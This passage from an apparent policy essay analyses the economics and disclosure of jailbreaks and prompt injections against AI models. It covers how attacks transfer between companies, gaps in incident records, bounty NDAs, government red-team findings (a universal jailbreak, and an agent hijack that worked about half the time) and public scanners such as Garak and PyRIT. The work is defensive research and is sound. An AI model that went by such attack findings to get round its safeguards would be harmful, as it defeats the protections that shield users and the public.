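In that case, the weakness was in something that many organizations share, and the repair had not reached all of them, as we would expect with AI models if the argument is right. Ordinary software can have shared weaknesses on a much larger scale. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, describes two serious flaws that researchers disclosed in October in PHP, a programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Some organizations took their sites offline while they installed the fix. A criminal who can attack most of the web through one flaw has less reason to work on prompt injections.

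People who want forbidden answers also have easier options than jailbreaking. Wright's article is mainly about a company that sells access to a deliberately unrestricted model. Anyone who finds that model capable enough doesn't need a jailbreak, however well jailbreaks transfer between models. The best-defended models still matter for tasks that only they can do.

Working defenses probably explain some of the gap. The chatbots' safeguards did react in GAO's test, and a criminal might have given up or lost an account at that point. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. This kind of monitoring works on a hosted model even after a jailbreak has succeeded, so it does not depend on recognizing the jailbreak. Nobody can monitor a model this way if it runs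 on the attacker's own computer.

**Unreported cases** could skew the record in the other direction. The user in the email scenario, for example, never learns that an attack caused the missed deadline. A company that notices an attack may choose not to report it. The published cases come largely from providers that looked for misuse and chose to report what they found, so a provider that looks harder may appear to have more misuse.

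The available records do not count failed attempts, so they cannot show whether few criminals are trying or many are trying and the defenses usually work. If a company records 20 successful injections in a month, the attack success rate is 10% if attackers made 200 attempts and 0.01% if they made 200,000. The 10% rate would suggest the first explanation, and the 0.01% rate the second.

Incident reports that leave out failed attacks also make it hard to estimate how often attacks transfer. An attack that appears in five companies' reports may have worked everywhere the attacker tried it, or it may have failed at 45 other companies that had nothing to report. Recorded repair times can also be wrong. A company that tests an old jailbreak once and sees it fail may conclude that it has fixed the flaw, but an attack that works one time in ten will fail a single test 90% of the time.

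### Sharing across company lines

The April 2025 note is also an example of a defense shared between companies. CERT/CC told five companies on the same day, so none of them had to discover the jailbreaks through its own users. Each still had to repair its own product, but a shared warning lets companies start repairs sooner, even if it doesn't reduce the work involved.

That time can determine whether an attack is profitable. If each company in the cost model acts only after an attack on its own system, the bulk attacker reaches all 200 targets and makes $18,000. If early victims warn everyone and all the systems have a fix after eight days, an attacker who reaches ten targets a day reaches only 80 and loses $4,800.

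Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, can keep warnings from reaching other companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that among developers of leading models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both handle jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programs that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot share a finding elsewhere without the company's consent. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models could therefore be paid for reporting it to one company and need that company's consent to warn the other four.

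Secrecy is useful here because publishing a jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous while the jailbreak still works. But the agreement could permit disclosure to other affected developers and not to the public. Developers also vary in how they respond to reports made outside the bounty programs. Mindgard found that Snap answered its report quickly with a clear position, while Anthropic's process did not address the substance.

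Companies have been more open with governments than with each other. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave British government researchers unreleased versions of its safeguards, along with models that had no guardrails. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to Claude and to its classifier for detecting jailbreaks, and the researchers found several prompt injections and a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI says CAISI's testers found ordinary software flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products that at first seemed impossible to exploit, but combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent worked about half the time. A government institute that sees several companies' products could notice that one attack affects them all, and so could the institutes that received the full set of attacks from the 2026 competition. An institute that notices this can protect the other companies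 only if it is free to warn them.

Public testing tools spread knowledge most widely. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Prompt Injection via "Correction" Tactic* describes a jailbreak that affected several models, and 0DIN released a related test through two free scanners, NVIDIA's Garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Any developer can run such a test on a new model, including small companies that cannot afford their own attack team. Attackers can run it too, which helps them against any company that has not. FAR.AI notes that someone could find the parts of some of its working jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching, so a public test of an old technique gives attackers little new information.

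Sharing defensive methods could help more than sharing attacks. Alongside its test, FAR.AI published a minimum standard based on protections that some developers already use. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defense, which suggests that Grok and Gemini were easy to break because their developers had not adopted methods available elsewhere. Adopting them would still take each developer engineering time and cause its models to refuse some requests, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

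Companies could also pool their records of attacks. If each gave a trusted body the number of attempts it detected, the number that succeeded and the date of each repair, that body could calculate real-world transfer rates without publishing any attack text. These records would miss undetected attacks, so the body would also need to plant harmless test attacks and count how many each company caught.
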